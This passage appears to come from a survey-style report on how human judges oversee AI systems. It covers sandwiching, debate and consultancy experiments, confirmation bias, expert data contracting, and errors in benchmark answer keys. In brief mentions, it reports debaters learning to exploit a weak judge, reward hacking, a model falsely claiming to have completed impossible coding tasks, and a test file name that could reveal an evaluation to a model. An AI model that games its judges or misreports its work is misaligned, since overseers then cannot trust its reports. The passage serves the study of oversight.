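With two groups of 107 and two hidden repeats per person, the accountants would make 4,708 judgements. At ten minutes each, these would take about 785 hours of professional time, which helps to explain why experiments with experts tend to be small. In the default-judgment study, each group produced 204 evaluations at 12 cases per person, so it had 17 people. If their unaided accuracy and correlation had matched the tax example, a study of that size would have had an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 75% to about 88%, but would probably have missed a rise to 80%. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, accuracy on related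 topics rose by almost eight percentage points after debate, but the change was not statistically significant.

The developer could reasonably decide that a five-point improvement isn't worth the trouble. To detect a rise from 75% to 85%, she would need only 25 accountants in each group. But she should decide this before she sees the results. If a study this small found no effect, that wouldn't show that the checklist is useless.

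### Objections to the programme

AI systems can now argue a case fluently, so the original reason for using human debaters has largely gone. Irving and Askell expected this, and proposed human debaters only until AI systems could take over. AI debaters also solve some of the problems with the early trials, because they don't blush or hesitate when they lie and a developer can train them to win, whereas experts in tax or physics may have had little practice at deception. However, the checklist experiment uses no debaters, and debates still have a human judge, so most of the questions about the judge are unchanged.

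Another objection comes from the essay *Social scientists interested in AI safety*, by a computational cognitive scientist, which argues that many people have read too much into the title of Irving and Askell's 2019 paper. According to the essay, the two were describing a job for a few researchers with doctorates who could program, run experiments on people and work with machine-learning teams, with perhaps two openings a year at most. One applicant for such a job at DeepMind reported that early interviews covered coding and neural networks but not research on people.

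That is useful career advice, but the count dates from when Irving worked at DeepMind, before AISI's grants. Readers aren't entirely to blame for the broad reading either, since the 2019 paper appealed to economists, political scientists and lawyers, and suggested that the work might eventually involve tens of thousands of participants. The small number of jobs doesn't mean there is little need for the work. A researcher in accounting could run the checklist experiment without knowing how to train a model, if a developer supplied the answers.

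The hardest objection is that experiments need known answers, while developers most need human judgement where nobody knows the answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses *fuzzy tasks*, which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement may be systematically wrong. It argues that when these tasks are hard to supervise, human approval does not indicate correctness. The tax checklist might work only because somebody already knew which mistakes to list. On a new kind of tax scheme, the checklist could even draw accountants' attention away from the mistake that matters.

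Irving and Askell reply that comparisons may carry over better than absolute results. On harder questions, accountants with the checklist probably won't still be right 80% of the time, but they might still do better with it than without it. The developer can partly test this by including mistakes that the checklist doesn't mention, and by asking about disputes now before the tax courts and scoring the answers once the judges rule. Contested cases are harder than most, and the rulings may take years, but nobody knows the answers when the accountants give theirs.

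Failure is easier to interpret than success. If accountants using the checklist keep approving wrong answers to settled questions, the developer has little reason to trust their approval when nobody can check the answer.

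## Experiments on judges who know less than the system they judge

The accountants in the checklist experiment could look up the rule behind each answer. As models improve, experts will see more answers in their own field that they could not have written and cannot easily check.

A model might recommend a treatment for a rare metabolic disease that a physician has seen only once. Her medical licence doesn't show that she knows more than the model about this disease, and it may be sensible for her to trust the model. If she approves every answer and the model is right 90% of the time, her labels will also be right 90% of the time. But they will be useless for training, because the model gets the same reward whatever it writes. A developer needs a judge who is more likely to approve a right answer than a wrong one, and overall accuracy doesn't show whether she is.

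### Sandwiching

Researchers can study this problem with people who know less than a current model, as long as other people know more than the model. Ajeya Cotra proposed such a design in 2021 and called it *sandwiching*, because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts. Once the non-experts think they have succeeded, the experts score the result. As an example, Cotra asked whether people with no medical training could get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or reading the medical literature.

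Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. Five people answered 100 multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, a collection that covers school, university and professional subjects. Five others answered 100 questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. With the model's help, participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they had unaided.

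These figures come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues left out the best participant on each task. Their unaided scores were 84% on the exam questions (compared with 57% for the other four) and 89% on the stories (compared with 49%). Both had outperformed the model, so they did not fit a design that requires people who know less than the model. With such small groups, the results depend heavily on who is included.

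The participants did better than the model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts and suggested that participants may have answered the exam questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. This is a simpler explanation than that they caught the model's mistakes.

This strategy can produce large gains. Imagine a participant who knows 40% of the answers and guesses the others from four options, so that she scores 55% unaided. The model is right 65% of the time, whether or not she knows the answer. If she answers the questions she knows and accepts the model's answers to the rest, she scores 40% + 0.6 × 65% = 79%. She beats the model by 14 percentage points without examining any of its arguments, and she accepts all of its mistakes on the questions she doesn't know. Once the model can correctly answer every question she can,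 the strategy is no better than accepting all of its answers.

The transcripts fit this explanation. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. Each extra message was associated with a 7% fall in the odds of being right. Recchia and colleagues found the same pattern in a replication that Bowman's team had run with a stronger model. However, hard questions also lead to long conversations, so questioning the model could have helped even though it was associated with wrong answers. The explanation also doesn't apply to the stories, which participants had no time to read. Conversation length had no significant relationship with accuracy on those, and the gain over the model remains unexplained.

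### Debates about a story the judge has not read

Irving and Askell hoped that hearing two opposing debaters would help a judge more than questioning one system. The first experiments with human judges were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew a story write one argument for the right answer to a question and another for a wrong answer. Judges who hadn't read the whole story were no more accurate when they read both arguments.

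*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports a second experiment, which added a round of counter-arguments because debaters normally reply to each other. The researchers recruited 32 freelancers and kept the 16 who judged best in a pilot. These judges could look at the story for a few minutes. They were right 74.8% of the time with the story and some quotations from it, 72.8% when they also read the arguments, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. The differences were not statistically significant. The quotations had improved accuracy in the first experiment, so judges apparently benefited from the quotations but not from the arguments.

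Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used harder questions from the same collection and hid the story from the judge. She saw only the short extracts that the debaters chose to reveal, which the software certified as genuine. The 19 participants, who included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The judge could question both sides and decide when to stop. Her score was

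$$\log_2 p - 0.05t$$

where $p$ is the probability she finally gave to the right answer and $t$ is the number of times she extended the debate. Raising $p$ from 80% to 85% earns 0.09 points and another round costs 0.05, so she should continue only if she expects to learn something.

The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single expert who has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. They intended consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human approval, in which the model has the correct answer but may deceive the judge. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. The judges started with almost no idea of the answer, so nearly everything they knew came from the experts.

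*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) explains that when a consultant shows no contrary evidence, the judge can't easily tell whether the consultant is being honest or hiding it. A second debater helps because it has a reason to produce that evidence. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, 52% of the errors in consultancy happened because the consultant obscured the evidence, while 46% of the errors in debate happened because the honest debater missed a good argument or quotation. The researchers therefore expect more skilled debaters to make debate more reliable and consultancy less reliable.

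When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate was no better than consultancy. In the 2024 experiment, which used AI debaters selected for persuasiveness, debate did help human judges. Most of the judges' remaining errors again occurred because the honest side chose poor quotations.

Hiding the story may explain why debate helped in these experiments and not in the earlier ones, but other differences could also explain it. The judges could ask questions, and Michael and colleagues used practised debaters and a different baseline. The closest medical comparison is a model that has read a patient's 2,000-page record and shows a physician the relevant pages, which she can understand once she sees them. A quotation would help her much less if the answer depended on biochemistry she had never learned.

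A judge also has to be able to follow a good argument. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) describes tests with AI judges, including 12 debates about logical puzzles in which the strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the wrong answer. In 11 of them the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's case.

### Debates about facts that anyone could know

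*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested debate without a hidden text. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic passenger aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The judges were members of the public, about half of whom began with a false belief about the topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the main debate condition and went from 51.3% to 48.8% in consultancy.

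The rise after debate was statistically significant but less impressive than it looks. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had 92 judges, so the 95% confidence interval for their final accuracy runs from roughly 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. These judges also started well below 50%. If the debates had merely confused them into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen to 50%, which is more than half the observed gain. The consultancy group started at about 50%, so guessing would not have raised its accuracy in the same way.

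When the researchers pooled judges' answers after the debate, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy. A developer could also discard doubtful judgements. Those made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but they were only 28% of the total.

Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not quite statistically significant. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), researchers gave AI judges the backgrounds and Covid-19 beliefs of human participants, and these judges were more accurate than the humans. But AI judges may already know the facts under debate, so they are a poor substitute for a physician who doesn't know them.

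A developer who trains models on a judge's verdicts also needs to know what the models learn from them. Most experiments on this have used AI judges. The 2026 debate paper cites Wells and colleagues, who rewarded debaters for convincing a weaker AI judge. Accuracy in mathematics improved, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. The paper also cites Kenton and colleagues, who found that debate training led to less reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) than standard training on AI feedback. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Engels and colleagues that compared four oversight games. Debate did best, but all four became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger relative to its supervisor.

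### Checking an answer the judge has already seen

In consultancy, a judge who always believes the expert will be correct half the time. Real models are right much more often, so it is harder to do better than a judge who always believes them. Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend comparing oversight methods with *open consultancy*, in which the model argues for whichever answer it has chosen. They knew of no published test with a leading model in which human judges did better using an oversight method than they did with open consultancy.

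Their own first attempt failed, because participants would have done at least as well by copying the AI model's answers. They gave 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers and let them question GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, while the people using it were right 69% of the time. A second group, who also read a short AI-written argument for each answer, scored 73%.

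The main experiment gave people more time and better sources. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first recorded how likely they thought each answer was to be correct. Then they read GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and gave a final estimate. Half also received six research suggestions from GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

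GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants who saw its suggestions answered 73% correctly, and those who didn't answered 74% correctly, a difference that could easily be chance. Each participant did about 16 hours of research, but neither group was more accurate than GPT-4 alone.

The participants' research had also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. Several participants said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and so concluded that it must be right. One added that the AI was right more often than not.

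Becoming more confident after an unsuccessful search is not always a mistake. If GPT-4 is right 75% of the time and research exposes 30% of its errors, a participant who finds no error should raise her confidence to

$$\frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.7} = 0.81$$

But she finds the error in 30% of the wrong answers, which should pull her average confidence across all of them down to about 57%. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead, probably because they gave too much weight to finding no error. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have made mistakes on questions where online sources are also misleading. Participants gained less confidence in wrong answers than in right ones, so their research was of some use.

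The suggestions may have failed because GPT-4 wrote them, and a model that hasn't identified its own mistake is unlikely to help someone else find it. For the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, rising to 55% for those it had marked as high priority. In the first wave of 67 participants, people with the suggestions did slightly but significantly worse than those without, perhaps because they worked through the list instead of thinking about the answer. The second wave showed no such effect.

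A better model could make the problem worse. *Confirmation bias* (2025), the longer version of the paper, cites tests in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made them less accurate when the consultants were wrong half the time.

The judges in all these experiments were students, freelancers or members of the public. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the bias might be weaker in experts, and a surgeon would surely have recognised some of GPT-4's mistakes about surgery. But the developer's problem arises when the system's answers go beyond what the surgeon knows. She too would then be looking for something to contradict a source that she knows is usually right. Only an experiment with surgeons could show whether their training makes them better at this than the freelancers were.

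### Dividing the work by the AI's confidence

Experiments on people working with AI give little reason to expect that adding a person will help. Recchia and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' (2024) review of 106 such experiments, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two did alone. When the AI was better than the people, the two together typically did worse than the AI alone.

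Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people only about the cases in which an AI fact-checker was unsure. They built the fact-checker at Google DeepMind to search the web and rate whether a sentence written by Gemini was accurate. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. Across 1,918 sentences, it was right 87.7% of the time. Individual members of the public were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of five or six people was right 80.6% of the time.

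On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were instead more accurate than the AI, with their majority verdict right 71.3% of the time and the AI right 60.5%. Using the people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

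Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it found difficult. About 70 people saw each version of its output:

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% correct | 61.5% correct |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% correct | 64.0% correct |
| Evidence, the AI's reasoning and its verdict | 86% correct | Significantly worse than no help |
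| Two sets of reasoning for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

People who saw the verdict and its reasoning relied on them too much. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to the AI. The quoted evidence informed people but left the decision to them. As in the experiments by Parrish and colleagues, evidence helped, but a short exchange of opposing arguments did not.

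When people with evidence took over the difficult sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Part of that increase may have come from practice, because some of these raters had taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, unaided raters from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%. By then, the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing people the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A developer would therefore have to keep testing whether the AI assistant still helps raters.

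The method also sends people only the sentences on which the AI has low confidence, so they never see the mistakes it makes with high confidence. The published figures imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them on sentences where its confidence was above the threshold. The answer key also came from human raters, though more careful ones, so it may contain mistakes that both groups of raters made.

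### How many mistakes debate can tolerate

In the theory of debate, two AI systems split a question into smaller ones until they disagree about something a person can judge. In a malpractice case, one system might claim that a hospital missed a bleed in a patient's brain, and the dispute might come down to whether the bleed is visible on Tuesday's scan. A physician then only has to look at the scan, rather than judge the whole case. The debate still has to reach the right result if she makes a mistake that other physicians would make too.

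Debate theorists have proposed a way to allow for mistakes in human judgement. They assume that people answer at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, tries to prove a claim, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may change people's answers to at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, in any way he likes. If Alice can still win, her argument does not depend on any set of answers that small, so it holds wherever the real mistakes are. For example, a medical argument that rested on one scan would fail because Bob could change the answers about that scan, but an argument that the scan, the blood tests and the nurses' notes each supported independently would survive unless he could change the answers about all three.

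The theorists suggest making a frozen copy of Bob at the start of the debate and having the copy decide which human answers to reject, so that Bob cannot adapt these choices as the debate proceeds. The developer can test the copy on a random sample of questions to check that it does not reject too many answers.

The fraction $\varepsilon$ is defined only for a particular set of questions. Suppose physicians are wrong about 1% of the questions that arise in ordinary practice, or 100 out of 10,000. Debaters trained to win have no reason to ask ordinary questions. If they learn which 100 the physicians get wrong, they can steer every debate towards one of them, and the physicians will be wrong every time. The developer can see which questions the trained debaters ask, but she still has to assume that people answer nearly all of those correctly.

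One reader of the proposal asked how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$ when many of the questions have no known answer. Part of the reply was that people often give better answers with more time, more colleagues and more specialised knowledge. A developer could compare quick answers with careful ones on a sample of questions. If they differed on 2% of the sample and the careful answers were right, $\varepsilon$ would be about 2%. But this would miss any mistake that the careful answers also contained.

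The theorists' other suggestion was to raise $\varepsilon$ until the system could no longer do useful work, then lower it a little. They admitted that this option was unattractive. It gives the developer about as much protection as she can get while keeping the system useful, which may be less than she needs.

The same reader pointed out that Bob's allowance of one per cent of all medical questions could include every question about fever in babies. If Bob can choose which answers to replace after he hears the topic, he can replace all the relevant ones, and Alice cannot then prove even a true claim about infant fever.

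### Fuzzy tasks and errors that nobody notices

Splitting up a question also helps only if people can judge the pieces. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, from the UK AI Security Institute, contrasts *crisp* tasks, such as proving a theorem, with the fuzzy tasks described earlier. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people reliably recognise a bus in a photograph, even though nobody can write a complete definition of what one looks like. Deciding what a set of experiments implies is harder. Most nineteenth-century physicists wrongly believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led the field to abandon the idea.

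The paper is about a plan to have AI agents do much of the research on whether their successors are safe. Human reviewers would check the agents' work, and the paper gives several reasons why they might miss more errors than they do in work by people. Training on reviewers' approval removes only the mistakes they notice. AI agents may also make mistakes that no person would. For example, an agent might test whether a model is deceptive using a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it was being tested. A reviewer might not think to check the file name.

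Errors can also enter when someone combines pieces of evidence that are individually sound. For example, ten AI-written papers might each report a result that is twice as likely if a new model is safe as if it is unsafe. Someone who started with even odds and treated the papers as independent would double the odds ten times, reaching 1,024 to 1, or 99.9% confidence that the model is safe. If all ten papers depended on the same assumption and amounted to one piece of evidence, the right odds would be 2 to 1, or 67%. Agents that share training data could easily produce such papers, and reviewers who share the assumption would not object to it.

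Physicists eventually corrected their mistake about the aether because they could run more experiments and being wrong in the meantime did little harm. Developers who release a dangerous model believing it is safe might not get a chance to correct their mistake. This argument is mostly theoretical and is strongest for systems much more capable than today's, but its starting point is less speculative. The paper cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. Such a false claim is easy to catch because the developer knows the task is impossible.

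*Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes two lines of research. One is to train models on easier tasks and learn to predict when their skill will carry over to harder ones. The other is to further develop methods such as debate so that they can combine uncertain answers whose errors are correlated. Choosing better judges and structuring their deliberation more would help but, according to the paper, would probably not be enough.

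To test these ideas, researchers need fuzzy tasks with known answers. They could use questions that experts find easy and non-experts find hard, as in sandwiching. They could also have one team hide errors in a collection of research papers and see whether another team, with AI assistance, can find them. But if a model knows more medicine than any physician, no expert can supply the answers. The paper suggests instead using research completed after the model's training data ends. Physicians who had not seen the results of a new drug trial could judge the model's prediction of those results, and the published results would show whether the physicians had judged correctly.

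## What happens when expert judgement is bought at scale

The experiments on judges involved at most a few hundred people, and the researchers knew the right answers. AI developers buy judgements from tens of thousands of professionals, usually through intermediaries, and often the only reference answer is the one a professional has just written.

### How the work is organised

PitchBook, a firm that sells data on private companies, estimates that the industry is worth at least $17 billion, according to Gold. The intermediary Mercor says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $133 each per day, which buys little more than an hour's work at Mercor's stated average of $111 an hour, so most of the contractors must be working part-time or waiting for work. Among Mercor's competitors, Surge AI counts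 its workers in the hundreds of thousands, according to the Swedish business site Dagens PS, and Scale AI claims more than 700,000 people with degrees.

The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 contractors for a feature in *The Verge* and *New York Magazine*, which a Chinese-language website reposted as *你可能會是下個目標* (2026). The last row of this table comes from his reporting, and the rest comes from Mercor's advertisements and web pages, which Dagens PS collected.

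| Work | Hourly pay |
|---|---|
| Physicians, advertised by Mercor | $110 to $250 |
| Finance specialists, advertised by Mercor | $60 to $180 |
| Lawyers, advertised by Mercor | $60 to $150 |
| Average AI trainer across the industry, by Mercor's reckoning | $31 |
| Tagging videos for Meta through Mercor | $21, later $16 |

The better-paid work resembles an assembly line. One contractor writes a question that a chatbot user might ask, along with the ideal answer (a "golden output") and a rubric. Others review the rubric or use it to grade a model's answers. Some write out every step that led to the ideal answer, phrased as a chatbot's reasoning, for the model to imitate. Sometimes developers want only questions that their model gets wrong, which contractors call "stumpers". For more elaborate tasks, a team of consultants or bankers spends days playing the staff of an invented company and produces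 a hundred or more documents. A second team then uses the documents to write questions that the model gets wrong.

The work comes in bursts because of how developers use it. A developer notices its model is weak in chemistry and orders data from chemists. Once a batch is ready, the job stops while the developer checks how the data affect the model. It may then want something slightly different, or only organic chemists, or nothing more. The intermediary has already quoted a price, so if new instructions make each task take longer, it cuts pay or asks people to work faster.

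*Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026) reports that contractors sign strict non-disclosure agreements. Many never learn who the client is or what the data are for, which can leave graders without information they need. A physician who doesn't know whether a model will answer parents or hospital staff has to guess how much a reply should explain. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed about twice as often when a conversation lacked relevant information.

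### Deadlines, pay and screening

A retail expert Dzieza interviewed had to write requests for business dashboards that a model would get wrong. Her target time fell from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half. She switched off the software that tracked her working time and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make her request harder. Then she asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded AI-generated and, if so, to make it sound more human.

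Data companies forbid experts from using chatbots to do their work, but some do it anyway. A Mercor spokeswoman acknowledged that some contractors had used AI to critique AI, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, and employees of data companies told Dzieza that preventing it was a constant battle. None of them gave a rate, so the practice may be rare or common. It matters because a chatbot may make the same mistakes as the model in training. If a physician has a chatbot draft her rubric on infant fever, and the chatbot follows an outdated rule, the rubric may reward the model for following it too, while the developer believes that a doctor wrote the rule.

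Deadlines can also change who does the work. Chris, a television producer, saw colleagues mention on Slack that a tricky task had taken them too long. They were gone by the next day. He began reading instructions with the timer off and finishing tasks unpaid. A contractor called Victoria told bianet, a Turkish news site, that her client drastically cut the time for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. Rules like these would penalise a physician who spent an extra 20 minutes checking a dose.

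The rubrics on Victoria's project kept changing, and team leaders rarely answered questions. When a rubric changes mid-project, grades from before and after the change follow different standards. Unless the developer records which version each person used, the resulting differences will look like ordinary disagreement between graders.

Mercor applicants first spend about 20 minutes talking to an AI interviewer, which asks about their CVs and their field. They can retake the interview up to three times, and some roles also require a written exercise, according to Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors. Mercor says it accepts 1% to 2% of applicants, but a low acceptance rate doesn't show that it chooses the right ones. The research on case specificity suggests that the result of a short test depends heavily on the few cases it covers. Retakes also help weak candidates. Someone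 with a 10% chance of passing each time has a 34% chance of passing at least once in four attempts, if the attempts are independent. Mercor could check how well the interview works by comparing people's results with their later accuracy on questions with known answers.

All these accounts come from people who agreed to talk to journalists, and unhappy contractors have more reason to agree. Heidi Hagberg, a Mercor spokeswoman, told Dzieza that many complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job instead of project work. Physicians may be in a stronger position than screenwriters. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says that developers want three to four times as much expert work as the company can supply, and one doctor told Fast Company that the hourly rate matched his medical pay. However, lawyers and scientists were among those who complained to Dzieza about contradictory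 instructions. The reports also don't compare work done in eight hours with work done in three and a half, so harm to the labels is plausible but has not been measured.

### Mistakes in expert-written answer keys

Outsiders can't inspect the training data that contractors produce, but they can inspect the public tests that experts write for AI models. The work is similar because in both cases an expert writes a difficult question and its answer, and other people review them.

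*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) presents a set of 2,500 questions written by specialists in dozens of subjects. The set includes only questions that the leading models of the time failed. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature. FutureHouse used one of its own AI agents and independent specialists to look for answers that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted. It found that about 30% of the answers were contradicted, about 50% had support in the literature and about 20% depended on interpretation.

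A published paper can be wrong, so a contradicted answer may still be right. Scale AI, which helped make the exam, ran its own check on a similar set of questions and put the rate of disagreement with the answers at 18%, or 25% when counted in a way closer to FutureHouse's. The original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

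Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, the company behind the Qwen models, later re-examined the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. They counted a question as valid if it was clear, consistent and complete enough to have a proper answer, and an answer as valid if it was correct, including its units and format. Outside specialists judged each item, AI models attempted it repeatedly, and in-house specialists made the final decision.

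| Result | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sound as published | 668 | 27% |
| Revised, then approved | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

This doesn't mean that three-quarters of the answers were wrong. Some revisions supplied a missing assumption or repaired faulty notation, and some questions stayed uncertain because specialists disagreed about them. Where the original wording or answer was wrong, the average accuracy of eight models rose by 30 to 40 percentage points after the revision, which suggests that the models had often been right. This evidence is partly circular, because the models' answers helped the team find suspect questions and sometimes repair them, so the new answers may lean towards those that models tend to give.

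FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. According to a notice of May 2026 in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the research organisation that runs the test had used AI to help review it and had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch released a new version in June that addressed errors in 42% of them. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives these numbers:

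| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |

The changelog gives no breakdown of the corrections by type, so the 42% may include wrong answers, badly worded problems and other faults. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a marketing agency's summary, describes the errors as small but critical. It also reports that the models' scores rose but their ranking stayed broadly the same.

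Much easier questions have similar faults. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and faults in automatic grading. It used statistical patterns in models' answers to select suspect questions for an expert to check. The expert found 16 invalid questions that an earlier revision had missed. Many answer keys for mathematics questions treated percentage growth or depreciation as a fixed amount each year. This error was systematic, and a reviewer who made the same mistake would have approved those keys.

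### Why errors gather in the hardest questions

Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong answer keys. A model solves 90% of the 950 sound questions, so it fails 95 of them. The wrong keys cost it another 50. Of its 145 apparent failures, about a third are errors in the key. As the model improves, it fails fewer sound questions, but the wrong keys remain:

| Sound questions the model solves | Sound questions it fails | Questions with wrong keys | Share of apparent failures due to wrong keys |
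|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 96% | 38 | 50 | 57% |
| 98% | 19 | 50 | 72% |

This assumes that the model never makes the same mistake as the key. If the 90% model made the same mistake on 10 of the 50 questions, it would be marked correct on those, and errors in the key would account for 30% of its apparent failures.

The calculation works even if mistakes are equally common in easy and hard questions, because picking out the questions that models fail concentrates the errors. Hard questions may also contain more mistakes to begin with, because few people can solve them well enough to check the answers. In FrontierMath, however, the share of faulty problems was slightly lower in the hardest tier. Epoch removed 14% of that tier and less than 2% of the others, perhaps because errors in the hardest problems are harder to repair.

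*From Small to Large* (2026) audited the answer keys of medical exam questions and found more apparent errors where most models agreed on a different answer. Twelve models answered the questions. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, then checked 612 of the keys without seeing the twelve models' answers. These included the keys for all 107 questions that every model had failed. Claude objected to 136 keys, and 125 of its objections survived a second reviewer's attempt to defend the key. On 94 of those 107 questions, at least eight of the twelve models had chosen the same alternative answer. Objections survived for 59 of these 94 keys (63%), compared with 66 of the other 518 (13%).

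AI models did all the checking, so if eight models and the auditor had all learned the same outdated treatment, the audit would mark a correct answer key as wrong. The researchers released the disputed questions for clinicians to check. Removing all 125 raised every model's score by two to three percentage points and hardly changed their ranking. The faulty keys therefore matter much more to a developer who collects the questions that models fail than to one who only wants to know which model is best.

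### Training on questions that models fail

A contractor who is paid only for questions the model gets wrong will submit only those questions. A good model gets few sound questions wrong, but it is marked wrong on nearly every question with an incorrect answer key. If 5% of her drafts have incorrect keys, the last column of the table above also gives the share of her submissions that will have them. That share rises as the model improves, even though she makes mistakes at the same rate.

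Models have improved enough that some experts now struggle to write problems that stump them. A linguist told Dzieza that he used to submit three or four rubrics a week, but by late 2025 he was lucky to manage one because the models kept finding the right papers. His own work may have been faultless, but as valid problems that stump the models become scarcer, flawed problems make up a larger share of what the developer receives, unless reviewers catch them.

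How a wrong answer key affects the model depends on whether the model ever gives that wrong answer. In the reinforcement learning described earlier, the model writes 16 replies to each question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If a typing error has turned a correct dose into an absurd one, no reply will match it, so all 16 will score zero and the model will learn nothing from the question, which wastes money but does no other harm.

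If the author believed the outdated rule about infant fever, and 5% of the model's replies follow it too, there is a 56% chance that at least one of the 16 replies will match the key, in which case training will make that kind of reply more common. Plausible mistakes are therefore the most harmful, and they are also the ones reviewers are most likely to share. Rubrics can do harm more often than single answers because replies can earn partial credit. A reply that follows the outdated rule may score above average because it meets that criterion, even if no reply meets the whole rubric.

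Researchers disagree about how much damage such errors do. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes errors in the reward by two rates: how often the checker rejects right answers, $a$, and how often it accepts wrong ones, $b$. A right answer then earns an average reward of $1 - a$ and a wrong one earns $b$, so training favours right answers as long as

$$1 - a > b$$

If the checker rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones, right answers receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. The model will learn more slowly but should still improve. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports observations consistent with some kinds of error mainly affecting the speed of learning. It also cites a 2025 study in which Qwen models learned mathematics even from incorrect rewards, and a rebuttal by Zhu and Kang, who found that errors harm performance.

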